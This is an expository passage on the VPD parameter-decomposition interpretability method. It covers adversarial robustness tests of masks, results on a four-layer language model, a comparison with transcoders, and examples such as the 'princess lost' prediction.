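An ordinary mask search would delete both parts, because this leaves the output unchanged and reduces the size penalty. The result would suggest that neither part matters on this input, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. VPD also tests other combinations, so it would have to mark both parts as important. With random mask values the average error is about 1.7, and an adversary can always find values that give an error of 5.

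A short explanation can reasonably omit two parts that cancel out if it only has to cover one input. The stricter rule, which tests removal in any combination, matters when we want to combine explanations. Without it, we could invent a new component for every training example, built to give the right output when everything else is off. Each example would need only one component, and the match would be perfect, but the result would be a lookup table containing no information about how the network works. Under the stricter rule, components invented for other examples are often partly on as well, and they spoil the output.

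The same rule implies that if one set of subcomponents explains the network's behaviour on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets combined should explain both. Ordinary masks do not guarantee this, and some of Mondorf and colleagues' string circuits stopped working when combined.

A strict test is especially important for VPD because the method learns so many parameters. In the language model described below, the subcomponents contain at least 60 million, over twice as many as the matrices they describe, and the importance network adds more. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, which limits the values they can take, but many useless decompositions would also meet that requirement.

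A test can also be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents have tiny effects on an output, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting it. Their total effect is 0 when they are all on or all off, and random masks typically change the output by only about 0.1. But an adversary can keep just the positive ones and change the output by 5. We probably wouldn't want to call all 1,000 important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges this problem but does not fully answer how much robustness is enough. It suggests requiring robustness to the removals a researcher might perform.

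### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these (about 2.1%) were important at a given token position.

They then measured how well the network still predicted text, leaving out Δ:

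| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that, with only its important subcomponents, the network predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training (last column). It predicts better when the unimportant ones are partly on, so together they still contribute something.

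The harder, adversarial test uses gradient ascent to find the most damaging masks that turn down only subcomponents VPD has marked as unimportant. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps of ascent, 3.8 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. By the usual formula, a network that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masks from the longer searches make the network confidently wrong.

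Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be", and one key subcomponent is active on the word "it". Together they make the verb attend to "it" in phrases like "it is". Most query and key subcomponents in this layer have weights in every attention head, which suggests that masking a single head would remove only part of each one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this spread as only indirect evidence that heads share a computation, and they examine particular behaviours to look for direct evidence.

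They also edited one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", changing its output so that the network would predict a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. A small trained adjustment to the same matrix, using 10 training examples, disturbed nearby tokens less than the edit did but unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The researchers had picked emoticons because the network seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so most edits would probably be harder.

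### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest equivalent on the activation side. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a much wider layer trained to produce the same output. Its units are called latents, and only a few are active for any token. The latents can be easier to interpret than neurons, but the transcoder is a new network that may compute the output differently. Subcomponents, by contrast, are part of the original weights, and the original nonlinearities still act on their outputs.

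Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with reconstructions from either VPD or transcoders. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, whether the researchers counted parts per module, per MLP output or by the number of weights involved. But they had trained VPD to match the network's final predictions and the transcoders to match each layer's activations, which favours VPD in a test of final predictions.

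They therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions as well. There are two ways to run a network with several replaced layers. Each replacement can read the activations of the original network, or it can read activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. A perfect reconstruction would do equally well both ways. These are the increases in loss for transcoders that replace one layer each:

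| Method | Tested as trained | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |

VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in both kinds of test. Bushnaq and colleagues thus found that, with matched training, the best transcoders did better than VPD when the test also matched how the transcoders had been trained. VPD's remaining advantage is that its performance changes less when the test changes. This is probably because a transcoder trained together with others learns to correct their errors, which improves its score but makes it a worse description of the layer it replaces. VPD's training includes many patterns of partial removal, so it has been exposed to more changes of this kind.

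Transcoders trained one at a time were more consistent. They increased the loss by about 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

VPD also seems less likely to split one function into many narrow ones, which often happens when researchers enlarge a transcoder. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% matched more than one latent in a version eight times as large. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% with the same eightfold difference in size. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the rule about removal in any combination, since extra copies of a function would interfere with it when partly on.

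### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues criticize earlier mask-learning methods mainly for training one mask for a whole set of inputs, using masks that follow the network's own axes, and testing the network only with the masked parts fully removed. If those parts were unimportant, removing them partly should also be harmless.

The first criticism applies to most weight masks but not to every activation mask, as DiffMask shows. The second depends on the network and the kind of part, since the 2026 results make neurons look like better units than before. The third applies to nearly all the searches described so far, and VPD can directly test how much it matters.

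Given "The princess lost", the small language model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways, once with an adversary and once by simply training a mask. The two searches used the same subcomponents but different masks.

| | Ordinary mask | Mask trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
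| Probability of "her" with the others turned down as far as allowed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability with the others turned down at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability with the others set by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. The same six also work for "The lady lost". But the masked network is more confident than the original, because the mask has removed parts that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the research that uses masks to find subnetworks.

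A second example shows the problem without using an adversary. On "< u , v", the network predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain second-layer attention subcomponents from the intact network cuts this to 0.015. When most of the network is already off, removing the same subcomponents leaves the probability at about 1, so a researcher who tested only the reduced network would wrongly conclude that they were unnecessary.

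Six subcomponents are therefore too few to explain the princess prediction, but 150 may be too many. Some of the 150 may be included only to withstand combinations that never arise in the intact network, like those in the example with 1,000 tiny effects. The larger set also does not fully meet the standard it was trained for, since an adversary can still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. Because Bushnaq and colleagues trained both masks to predict the right word, neither reproduces the network's uncertainty when everything else is turned down.

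Unlike an activation mask, VPD doesn't require the researcher to choose a replacement value, because turning a subcomponent off removes its contribution to the weights. This doesn't completely settle which baseline to compare against, though. One attention subcomponent in the last layer acts much like a bias, and removing it ruins the bracket prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of later activations. VPD counts this nearly constant signal as an important mechanism, while an activation mask that used means as replacement values would probably treat it as background.

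VPD's way of dividing the network may also not be the only good one. The researchers ran VPD from different random starting points and matched each direction in one run with the most similar direction in the other. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write to and 0.52 for those they read from, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally good decompositions, in which case even a perfectly robust list of subcomponents would be just one of them.
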